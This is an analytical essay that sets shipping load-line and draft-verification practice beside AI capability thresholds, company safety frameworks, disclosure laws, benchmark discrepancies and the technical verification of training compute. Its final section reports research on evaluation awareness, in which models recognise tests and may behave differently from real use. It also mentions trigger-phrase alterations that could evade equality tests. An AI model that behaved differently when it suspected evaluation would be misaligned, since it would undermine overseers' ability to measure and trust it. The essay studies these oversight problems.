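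The crew of the John J. Boland, a bulk carrier on the Great Lakes, knew their draft limit but misunderstood what it included. In April 2023 the ship was loading stone at Port Dolomite, Michigan, under a plan that kept its draft to 26 feet 8 inches. According to *Misguided Draft Guidance Causes Bulk Carrier Grounding in Lake Huron* (Schuler, 2024), which summarises the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, the first mate wrongly believed that the draft guidance already included a safety factor, "usually" 18 inches, that would leave at least that much water beneath a ship loaded to the stated figure.

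The ship grounded during loading. The crew freed it with its mooring lines and carried on, and it grounded again. The master then used the main engine to pull it off, which scraped the hull further along the bottom. The crew found flooding and damage after setting sail. The board blamed the operating company's inadequate guidance on planning for enough clearance.

The mate's mistake would be easy to repeat with an AI threshold. If a company says it will add safeguards when a model can give novices meaningful help with a biological weapon, a reader can't tell whether the company will act at that point or some way before it. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, did state a margin. The company aimed to design its tests to give warning while a model's effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in method) was still roughly a factor of six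 below the dangerous level.

### The mark that owners placed themselves

The Merchant Shipping Act 1876 required a load line on each side of the hull, drawn horizontally through a disc 12 inches across, but let the owner decide where to place it. An owner who intended to overload the ship could comply by painting the disc high up. According to an often repeated story, one owner in Cardiff had it painted on the funnel.

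In 1890 Parliament ended the owners' freedom to choose where to put the disc, and the Merchant Shipping Act 1894 restated the rule that the Board of Trade had to approve its level. The board could draw on work by Lloyd's Register, a private society that inspected and classed ships. In 1835 the society had recommended 3 inches of hull above the water for every foot of depth in the hold. Its experts knew that this rule was crude, and by 1882 they had replaced it with tables that took much more account of a hull's shape. The government adopted those tables.

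The 1876 law had some value. It put a mark on every ship that sailors, insurers and newspapers could see, and it was easier for Parliament to move an existing mark than to introduce one. But 14 years is a long time to wait when people are already drowning, and the government could take over deciding where the mark should go in 1890 partly because Lloyd's Register had spent decades working that out. Thresholds for AI systems have had only a few years of such work.

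### How AI companies change their thresholds

AI companies set most capability thresholds themselves, much as a shipowner might mark the draft limit on their own ship. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish frameworks with thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each company would choose its own thresholds, with input from governments and others where it thought that appropriate. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

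The companies publish these documents, and some have orderly procedures for changing them. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can appoint directors. Anthropic promised to post any new version before it took effect, with a log of the differences, but did not promise a minimum notice period.

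The gap mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic was about to apply a stricter security standard to a model for the first time. On May 14 it narrowed that standard, which no longer had to cover theft by some employees with access to the systems that handle a model's weights. Eight days later it released the model, Claude Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, complained that the company had quietly weakened its requirements. Whether or not the change was justified, Anthropic was able to change the limit shortly before its own model had to meet it, while a shipping line cannot change the canal's limit for its own waiting ship.

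OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows a different kind of change. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements after confirming that the risks have changed and publicly announcing the adjustment. The reasoning is that one company's restraint achieves little if the same danger exists elsewhere. Panama has no counterpart to this provision. If Suez accepts a deeper ship, the Authority can't raise its own limit in response, because that wouldn't make Gatun Lake any deeper.

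In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to stop training or releasing more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The new version of its policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and several of the most demanding safeguards are now only industry recommendations. The company kept a narrower intention to delay if it was leading the field and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. It also promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months.

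Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME magazine that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company argued in the policy that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic also had technical reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and it doubted that any company could reach the highest levels of security without government help.

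Chris Painter, the policy director of METR, who had seen a draft, welcomed the emphasis on openness but worried that without sharp thresholds the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. His worry is central to the comparison with ships, since a hard limit is useful because everyone can tell when a ship has passed it.

Kaplan's argument is reasonable for a company in a race, which is a reason not to rely on companies to limit themselves. British shipowners similarly complained that foreign ships could load more deeply and take their trade. Parliament responded in 1906 by requiring load lines on foreign ships that called at British ports, and an international agreement followed in 1930. A limit on every competitor removes the excuse, but only a government, or several together, can impose one.

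Notice also serves different people in the two cases. At Panama, the Authority gives notice before a cut to protect operators, who have to obey a limit that someone else sets. An AI company that writes its own limit already knows about any change, so notice would instead give time to outsiders who might object. They need it most before the company loosens a limit. A rule for company frameworks would therefore have to reverse the canal's practice, with tighter limits taking effect at once and looser ones after a delay.

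### What the law makes developers publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act makes part of this voluntary system mandatory. The largest developers must write a framework that explains, among other things, how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. They must follow the framework and review it at least once a year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

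The deadline runs from the date of the change, so a developer can loosen a threshold on the first of the month, release a model on the second and explain the change on the thirtieth. The canal, by contrast, gives three weeks' warning before a change. The deadline is still much better than nothing, because a company can no longer drop a commitment and hope that nobody compares the two versions.

Developers must publish, among other things, each new model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. They may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

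European law requires less public disclosure but more private disclosure. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must also give technical documentation to regulators on request, and tell companies that build on a model about its abilities and limits. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models, completed in July 2025, developers of the most powerful ones give the Commission's AI Office their full safety framework and publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

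Neither law sets a numerical limit on a model's capabilities. Each developer still chooses its own limit, much as a shipowner chose where to paint the disc under the 1876 Act. By contrast, the compute thresholds that bring a developer under these laws are exact and the same for everyone, and the EU has a procedure for changing its figure. The Commission can propose a new one, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, which can be extended by another three. California's technology department will recommend updates to the state law's definitions each year, but the legislature has to pass them.

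### Whether AI moves too fast for notice

A critic could accept all this and still think that notice periods belong to a slower industry. METR found in November 2026 that the length of software task a model can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. If that pace holds, the growth during any waiting period is:

growth = 2^(waiting period ÷ doubling time)

Over three weeks this gives 2^(21 ÷ 110), or about 1.14, so models would handle tasks about 14% longer by the time a new limit took effect. Over the three months that the EU allows for objections, the factor is about 1.8. Over the two years that a legislature might need to pass a new law, it is about 100. Task length is only a loose guide to danger, but by this measure three weeks' notice makes little difference even at the present pace, and the serious delay comes from making the rule.

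That suggests deciding in advance how to change a limit, as the Canal Authority does. The Authority has already settled the margin, so when the lake falls it only has to work out the new limit. An AI regulator could similarly commit to recalculating a compute threshold every quarter from a published estimate of how fast methods are improving. The estimate would be more disputed and uncertain than a lake level, but quicker to update than a statute.

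The right length of notice also depends on how long operators need to comply. A cargo ship needs weeks because its crew can't easily unload in mid-ocean. A factory that has to lower its purchasing agent's spending cap from $500 to $300 needs perhaps a day to warn its buyers, and in an emergency it could comply without notice. A developer halfway through a training run that lasts months would find it much harder to comply, and would have a fair claim to some sort of waiver. But a waiver for a model is riskier than one for a ship because the model may be used for years, so a regulator would do well to set an end date for the waiver.

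### Whether a public line invites crowding

When a limit is published as an exact number, operators also learn how close they can go. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of AI chips that combined high computing power with a chip-to-chip connection of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The rule covered Nvidia's A100. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which did calculations just as fast but had a connection of 400 gigabytes per second. A year later, US officials rewrote the rule without the connection-speed test.

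Ships also load close to their limit, and the Authority accepts this. A shipping line that may load to 49 feet will do so if it has the cargo, because every unused inch costs money. The ship remains safe because the Authority has already left 5 feet of water between the limit and the high spots on the bottom. The Boland had its accident near its limit because that margin existed only in the mate's mind.

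The chip rule failed for a different reason. Officials cared about how useful a chip would be for training AI models, but connection speed was a poor measure of that, so Nvidia could reduce the speed and keep most of the usefulness. A shipowner can't do the same, because the only way to reduce a ship's draft is to make it float higher. Crowding is therefore a real objection to limits on compute and test scores, which a developer can satisfy without making a model much safer. It has less force against a spending cap, provided the factory has allowed for an agent that spends right up to the cap.

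Regulators could respond by publishing the pass mark and subjects of a test but withholding the questions, which would make it harder for a developer to train a model specifically to pass. Keeping the limit itself secret would be a mistake, because operators can't plan around a number they don't know, and an official could relax a secret limit for a favoured company without anyone finding out.

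## Declared state and measured state

A port can find out whether a ship exceeds the published limit by asking the crew how deep it sits or by sending someone to look at the hull. Asking is cheaper and the answer is usually right, but when a few centimetres matter, ports tend to send someone anyway.

### What the crew types in

Most large ships carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts the ship's name, position, speed, draft and other details by radio to nearby ships and shore stations. The position comes from satellite navigation, but the crew enters the draft by hand. According to Lehmann's *What is self reported AIS draught data?*, international guidelines advise entering the voyage's maximum draft at the start and amending it as needed. Many ships have sensors that monitor draft, but these don't update the broadcast. The figure can therefore be missing, mistyped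 or left over from an earlier voyage.

In *Estimating vessel payloads in bulk shipping using AIS data*, Jia, Prakash and Smith (2019) matched broadcast drafts to port agents' cargo records, with a final sample of 4,928 port calls by large ships carrying coal and iron ore. Some ships that had just left a loading port were broadcasting the draft of a ship in ballast (carrying water instead of cargo to keep it steady), apparently left over from before they loaded. Ships of this size typically load more than 150,000 tonnes, so the true draft would have been several metres greater.

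Ships heading south-west through the Dover Strait report to the coastguard by radio and broadcast many of the same details by AIS. For *Training and Technology Onboard Ship* (Bailey, Ellis and Sampson, 2008), coastguard staff compared the two for a week in each of three years. In 2004, 84 of 806 ships (10.4%) had at least one discrepancy. The share fell to 7.9% in 2005 and 3.5% in 2007. Draft was the second most common discrepancy, after destination. Most of the drafts differed by a metre or less, but one tanker broadcast 7 metres and reported 11 by radio.

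Both figures came from the crew, so comparing them would not reveal an error if an officer gave the same wrong draft twice. The improvement may also be smaller than it looks, because by 2007 the coastguard's staff had begun reading the broadcast draft to the officer and letting them correct it, instead of asking for the figure. As Bailey and colleagues acknowledge, an officer who hadn't understood could simply agree.

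Most of these discrepancies were probably honest mistakes, but some false broadcasts are deliberate. Kystverket, the Norwegian Coastal Administration, warns people who download its AIS records that the data contain many errors. It blames badly set up equipment, among other things, and users who intentionally alter what they send, for example to hide their position.

Honest mistakes tend to go in both directions and become rarer once somebody points them out, as seems to have happened at Dover. A crew hiding excess draft will always understate it, and has most reason to do so when the ship is over a limit. A port therefore can't learn much from an average error rate about the few ships it most needs to catch.

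### Reading the hull

Someone who reads a ship's draft from outside can catch a wrong declared figure without knowing whether the crew was careless or dishonest. The Panama Canal Authority forbids crews to climb or hang over the side while the ship is in a lock chamber, so they depend on the lock staff for the draft reading.

When a reading shows that a ship is too deep, the consequences depend on which ocean it came from. In the older locks, a ship from the Pacific has to turn round and go back to sea, and the Panama Canal Authority treats its passage as completed. A ship from the Atlantic waits at anchor in Gatun Lake until the Authority decides that it can safely continue.

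In many ports someone circles the ship in a small boat and reads the marks. *Inaccuracies in Draught Surveys*, a bulletin from the ship insurer West P&I, describes how these readings can go wrong. Rust, weed and poor paint can hide the numbers. Waves move the waterline up and down, so the reader has to estimate the middle. The marks are also harder to see in the dark, or when looking down from a high wharf at the curve of the stern. A river current flowing under a moored ship can cause squat.

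Small errors in measuring draft are expensive for the cargo's buyer. According to West P&I, getting the average draft wrong by 2 centimetres misstates the weight of a small bulk carrier by about 68 tonnes and that of the largest kind by about 300. Cargo weights calculated from draft typically vary by 0.5 to 1%, partly because the surveyor also has to allow for ballast, fuel and any mud in the tanks. A canal authority doesn't need to know the cargo's weight, and a 2-centimetre error uses up little more than 1% of Panama's 1.52-metre margin.

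Engineers have been trying to replace the boat with cameras. *Multi-Task Learning-Enabled Automatic Vessel Draft Reading for Intelligent Maritime Surveillance* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier camera method with an error of up to 0.3 metres, a fifth of that margin. That method recognised only the whole numbers on the scale. The paper's own system also detects the waterline, and uses the regular spacing of the marks to correct numbers misread because of stains or damage.

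Technolution's *Digital Draft Measurement* describes a commercial system with cameras on both sides of a channel. The company says the system reads draft marks to within a few centimetres and refers doubtful results to a human operator. The accuracy figure comes from the seller, but a port could easily check it with a boat.

Zhou and Zhang, in *Design of a Dynamic Ship Draft Detection System in Inland Navigation*, preferred sound for China's rivers. Cameras do badly when a ship is leaning, and lasers do badly in murky water. In their design, a row of underwater sensors sends ultrasonic pulses towards the bottom of a passing ship and picks up the echoes. For a sensor directly beneath the hull, the sum is:

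draft = depth of the sensor − (speed of sound × echo time ÷ 2)

Suppose the sensor is 18 metres below the surface and sound travels through the water at 1,500 metres per second. An echo that returns after 5.33 milliseconds has come from a hull 4 metres above the sensor, so the ship's draft is 14 metres. The method doesn't rely on painted marks, so it would expose a scale painted in the wrong place. Zhou and Zhang were proposing a design and gave no error rate for it.

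These methods fail for different reasons, so one can be used to check another. A port that doubts its cameras can send a boat to take a reading, and a master who disputes that reading can ask for another.

### The ship that was 19 inches too deep

Southwest Pass is the main ship channel between the Mississippi River and the sea. The bar pilots, who guide ships across the shallows at the river's mouth, publish a recommended loading draft. By early 2012 they had reduced it to 44 feet (13.41 metres) because federal money for dredging was short. Steamship Mutual's *Southwest Pass, Mississippi River* (2012) reprints the message the pilots sent when some crews stopped taking the figure seriously.

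When the pilots lowered the recommended draft after a ship had loaded, they worked with the industry to get the ship through, provided that the pilot on board thought it safe. But some ships were arriving from sea after loading past the recommendation, and a growing number were loading past it at docks on the river.

Then an agent asked whether the pilots would move an outbound ship with a draft of 44.4 feet, about 5 inches over the recommended 44. The pilots later learned that the ship had loaded to 45.6 feet, about 19 inches over, and that those responsible had known the recommended draft. The master adjusted the ship's trim, which reduced its greatest draft to 44.8 feet, and still asked to go. The pilots refused that evening, and the ship headed back to the dock to unload cargo that the pilots said "should have never been loaded".

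The agent wasn't necessarily lying. The 44.4 feet may have been the draft the ship's side hoped to reach by trimming, or a number the agent was passing on from somebody else. The pilots didn't have to settle that, because they only needed to know that the ship was deeper than 44 feet.

The pilots announced that, from that day, no ship more than 1 inch over the recommended draft would go through in either direction. The only exception was for ships already on their way when the pilots lowered the figure, which would be assessed on arrival. An inch (2.54 centimetres) is about as precise as a careful draft reading can be, so the new tolerance covered measurement error and left almost no room for bargaining. Steamship Mutual introduced the message with a slightly stricter version of the rule, warning that ships "even 1 inch over" would not get through.

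### What AI developers declare

The system card, which a developer publishes with a new model, is usually the closest equivalent for a leading AI model to a draft typed in by a ship's crew. It typically gives test scores, describes the safeguards and known failings, and states whether the developer thinks the model has crossed any of its capability thresholds. Some cards include results from outside testers. Cards often omit simple physical facts. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, for example, withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety.

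The law now requires some further declarations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act makes the largest developers send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, and the largest developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation. In Europe, regulators can ask how much compute and time a general-purpose model's training took and how many parameters the model has.

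The Californian law punishes false statements, so it has to separate honest error from concealment. The lock staff at Panama never have to do this, because they turn away any ship over the draft limit, whether or not its crew lied. A fine for lying deters only developers who think they might be caught.

OpenAI's o3 model shows how a declared score can mislead without being invented. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions on which no other model had passed 2%. Epoch AI, the research organisation that built the set with OpenAI's funding, tested the o3 released to the public in April 2025 and found that it scored about 10%.

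Epoch offered several innocent explanations. OpenAI might have let the model compute for longer or given it better supporting software, and had probably tested it on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. ARC Prize, which had tested the December model, added that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for use in products. OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower score close to Epoch's, but news coverage focused on the 25%.

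Meta released Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. That score ranked second, but it belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, as Meta's announcement briefly mentioned, and not to the model that people could download. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. It then added the public version to the rankings, where it came 32nd.

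In both cases someone had measured a real model, but not the one the public got. A canal avoids this mistake because the ship in the lock is the ship about to cross. Outsiders caught Meta's substitution within days, partly because the company had published the weights and anyone could compare the two versions' answers. It is harder to tell whether a score reflects a model's true ability, especially if the model can recognise a test, but there is no point in asking until the tester has the right model.

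### Checking which model is running

When a model's weights are public, part of the check is easy. The developer publishes a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file, and anyone who downloads the weights can repeat the calculation. If even one number in the file has changed, the hash will almost certainly be different. But most people use models that run on a company's computers, where they can't see the file.

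Gao, Liang and Guestrin devised a test for that situation in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The tester sends each prompt several times to both the service and a trusted copy of the model. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the tester compares the distributions of answers rather than single replies. The tester then calculates how often two identical models would differ that much by chance.

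The test detected various kinds of alteration with a median success rate of 77%, using an average of ten answers per prompt. In the summer of 2024, the researchers tried it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave a different distribution of answers from the weights Meta had released.

Such a mismatch doesn't prove deceit, since a company may have compressed the model to save money. Like a draft reading, the test detects a difference whatever its cause. But it needs a trusted copy of the model, and for a closed model only the developer has one, so a regulator would have to require developers to deposit a copy somewhere secure. The test could also miss a model altered to behave differently only when a user types a particular phrase.

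### Measuring compute and training

An outsider can estimate training compute from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. If 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, run for 90 days at 40% utilisation, they perform about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An inspector can count the chips, and a power meter can show how long they ran, but the utilisation is partly guesswork. If it could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, the total is between 4.7 × 10²⁵ and 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

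That is an error of about 25% either way, while a 3-centimetre error on a 15-metre draft is 0.2%. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, developers need only believe that their estimates are within 30%. This is accurate enough for a threshold of 10²⁵, which our imaginary run easily exceeds on any assumption, but far too imprecise to enforce a cap of 6 × 10²⁵ with anything like a one-inch rule.

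It is harder to establish whether a training run followed a rule, because the run is usually over by the time anyone asks. Suppose a law forbids training on the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses. The developer can hand over its data, its code and the copies of the model it saved during training, but an inspector still has to find out whether those produced the finished model.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, discuss a method called proof-of-learning. The inspector picks segments of the run at random and repeats them on trusted computers. In each one, the saved model at the start should turn into something very close to the saved model at the end. If every false segment fails when repeated, then:

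chance of catching a false record = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Here f is the share of segments that are false and n is the number repeated. If 1% of the segments in a long run are false, repeating 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one segment in 10,000 is false, which might be enough to hide a small collection of forbidden data, the chance falls to 3%.

The calculation also makes the inspector's job look easier than it is. Repeating a segment on different chips can give slightly different results, so the inspector has to accept near matches, which a forger can try to produce. Baker and colleagues listed detecting data and code designed to fool such checks among the unsolved problems.

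### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues set out to solve a much harder problem than the canal's. They wanted to know how governments that distrust each other could verify an agreement on AI, even if one of them was determined to cheat. They considered only work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months, and found that inspectors would need to establish four things:

- The declared work happened as described.
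- The models, data and code involved complied with the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- No large data centres or collections of chips remained hidden.

A cheat needs only one gap in the inspections. If inspectors would catch 95% of false descriptions but only 40% of hidden data centres, a sensible cheat will build a hidden data centre and face a 40% risk of being caught. Lock staff don't have this problem, because a ship's whole hull must enter the lock.

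The paper proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks. The table gives their state in July 2025, when the paper appeared.

| Layer | What it could detect | Cooperation needed from the developer | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | False accounts of training, outputs or test results; unrecorded work | High: it must use suitable chips with the features switched on | Commercial versions exist, but attackers could probably defeat them |
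| Network taps between chips | Data traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | High: access to the equipment, and to keys if the traffic is encrypted | Limited versions seem feasible; the strongest need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other physical sensors, plus repeated training segments | Computing that the declared work doesn't explain; records that don't reproduce | High: access to buildings and training records | Could be added to existing chips; methods of analysis are unfinished |
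| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Moderate: they work better if staff can meet inspectors regularly | Could start soon; reliability unclear |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions and slips | Moderate: it must make staff available | Could start soon; reliability unclear |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden data centres | None | Already in use for other agreements; other countries can't easily check the findings |

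The chip features come closest to measuring the work directly. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. Confidential Computing lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without showing the data to each other. Together, these features could let a chip sign a certificate confirming that a particular model produced a particular output. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests of this sort with Anthropic and the privacy software non-profit OpenMined.

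The developer has the instrument in its own building and may be able to tamper with it. Baker and colleagues cite several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets broke the security features of leading companies' chips. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these technologies. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware itself after the chip is made, and replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

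Network taps and sensors avoid that problem by keeping the measuring device separate from the chip. An inspector with power readings would look for declared work that ran suspiciously slowly, or chips that used more electricity than the work required. Precise results might require a device on every chip, which means millions of devices. One device per rack of servers would be cheaper but less accurate.

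Even a modest error can leave a lot of computation unaccounted for. If a group of data centres performs 10²⁷ FLOP in a year and inspectors can account for all but 5%, the remainder is 5 × 10²⁵, five times the European threshold. As training methods improve, a developer can also do more with that 5%.

The other layers rely on people, and big projects involve many. OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4 has 287 names, and Google DeepMind's list for Gemini has 1,254. Keeping that many people quiet about a violation would be difficult, but a violation might need only a few trusted staff, and developers will need fewer engineers as AI takes over more of their work. California's law already protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers, and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous way to report them.

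Intelligence agencies are the only layer of verification that doesn't need cooperation from the developer or its government. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies rather than from its own inspections. But a company accused on the basis of secret intelligence can't ask for the evidence to be checked again, as a ship's master can ask for a second reading of the draft.

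Secrecy makes every technical layer harder to build. A ship's draft is worth little to a competitor, so nobody minds if lock staff read it. An AI inspector may need access to model weights and training code, among a developer's most valuable property, and a badly designed tap could be used for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that both sides examine the devices' designs, and that tests run on guarded computers that release very little information, perhaps only a pass or a fail. These measures would make the developer's secrets safer, but everyone else would have to trust the people who checked the computers.

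## Measuring capability when the system may recognize the test

Even if an inspector has the right model, running on computers that both sides trust, finding out what the model can do is harder than reading a scale on a hull. To learn whether it can break into a well-defended network, the inspector has to give it a network to attack and see what happens. Unlike a ship's draft, the result depends partly on how well the inspector draws out what the model can do.

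A model that completes a task without cheating has shown that it has the skill. If it fails, it may lack the skill, or the tester may have worded the task badly, stopped too soon or had bad luck. A capability limit depends on these failures, because a regulator who clears a model for release is relying on what the model can't do.

Testers try to reduce the doubt through elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance a model can give. They rewrite the instructions, supply tools, allow more time and attempts, and sometimes train the model further on similar tasks. A low score after weak elicitation gives only a minimum, like a depth sounding made with too short a line, and the model's true capability could be far greater.

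### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. In November 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the two setups differ, using an earlier version of the model. On the standard setup, which is the same for every company, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories, so the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model computes before it acts:

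| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

One model therefore scored anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9%. On the standard setup it did worse with low effort than with none, so a tester couldn't assume that more computing always helps. The best adapted run scored higher than the best standard run and cost less, at about $18,800 compared with about $26,100.

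In July, OpenAI complained about the standard setup in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its GPT-5.6 Sol model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on the standard setup. The Decoder reported that this setup discarded the model's reasoning after each action. ARC Prize replied that it left out company-specific settings to keep the comparison fair.

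Both positions make sense for different purposes. A ranking requires the same conditions for everyone, but a regulator enforcing a capability limit needs the highest score anyone could reasonably get, since users and attackers will pick whichever setup works best. If a regulator had set a limit of 80% and tested only on the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra would have passed with almost 10 points to spare, but exceeded the limit by 20 points on the adapted setup.

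A ship's officers can calculate its draft in a freshwater lake from its draft at sea, but nobody has a formula for calculating an AI system's score in one test setup from its score in another.

### Right once and right every time

Chance also affects a score, because a model may get a question right on one try and wrong on the next. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture are not steaming. They wrote 544 questions in 136 families of four, each testing the same skill with small changes in wording or layout. They kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, and only families in which at least three out of four people had answered the original question correctly.

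The researchers then asked 18 models each question six times. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, compared with 91% for individual people on the original questions. But the average for those five models fell to 86% when they had to answer all four questions in a family correctly, four times each.

The consistency score for one question is the chance that four answers, drawn at random from the six, are all correct:

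consistency = C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

Here c is the number of correct answers, and C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of them. A model that is right five times out of six has a single-try score of 83%, but its consistency score is 33% because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four contain no mistake. To score a whole family, the researchers multiplied the scores of its four questions.

If mistakes fell evenly across the questions, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The real average was much higher, so the mistakes must cluster in particular questions. Across the models, 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception. An inspector can look for weaknesses like that, which would not be possible if the errors were purely random.

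Consistency matters most when a model must never fail, for instance when it must refuse every request for help with a bioweapon. A dangerous ability calls for the opposite calculation, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a network on each attempt, 100 independent attempts give it a 99.4% chance of getting in at least once. A tester who stopped after ten attempts would have a 60% chance of seeing no success. A capability limit therefore has to include the number of attempts the tester makes, which should reflect how many a real attacker could make.

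### Measuring in hours of human work

METR has come closest to a general scale for ability, in a unit that means something outside the test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, timed by how long human experts take, at which a model should succeed with a given reliability. The usual reliability is 50%. METR runs models on software tasks with known human times and fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

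chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

In this formula, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If β were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks that take people less than about 7 hours.

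In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. The full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The main reason is that once a model succeeds at nearly every task in the set, its results give only a minimum, just as a scale painted up to 15 metres can't show that a ship draws 17.

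METR keeps having to add longer tasks to its test set. In January 2026 it expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take 8 hours or longer from 14 to 31. By February, models had nearly exhausted the larger set as well. Adding long tasks takes a lot of work because somebody has to do them. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

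Estimates at the top of the scale are correspondingly imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In January METR put its usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for the newest models. In March it corrected a mistake in its analysis, lowering its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

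Much of the doubt comes from the estimates of how long tasks take humans. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis without assuming that METR knew these times exactly. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to about four months of progress at the current pace. METR's work is therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of how capable any one model is, which is what an enforcer needs to know.

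Steps on the time-horizon scale also vary in difficulty, unlike a centimetre of draft, which is the same anywhere on the hull. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult tasks of each length are for a model. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the time by ten.

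The unit also means different things for different kinds of work. In the January note, METR estimated that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. Work that requires judgment is harder to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI tests and its staff found none of them useful, although the newest models had risen within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above".

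### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test, may make a score misleading, because the model may behave differently in tests than in real use. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended.

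Models have been able to tell tests from real use for some time. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Test tasks tend to be tidier than real ones, which helps explain how models can tell them apart.

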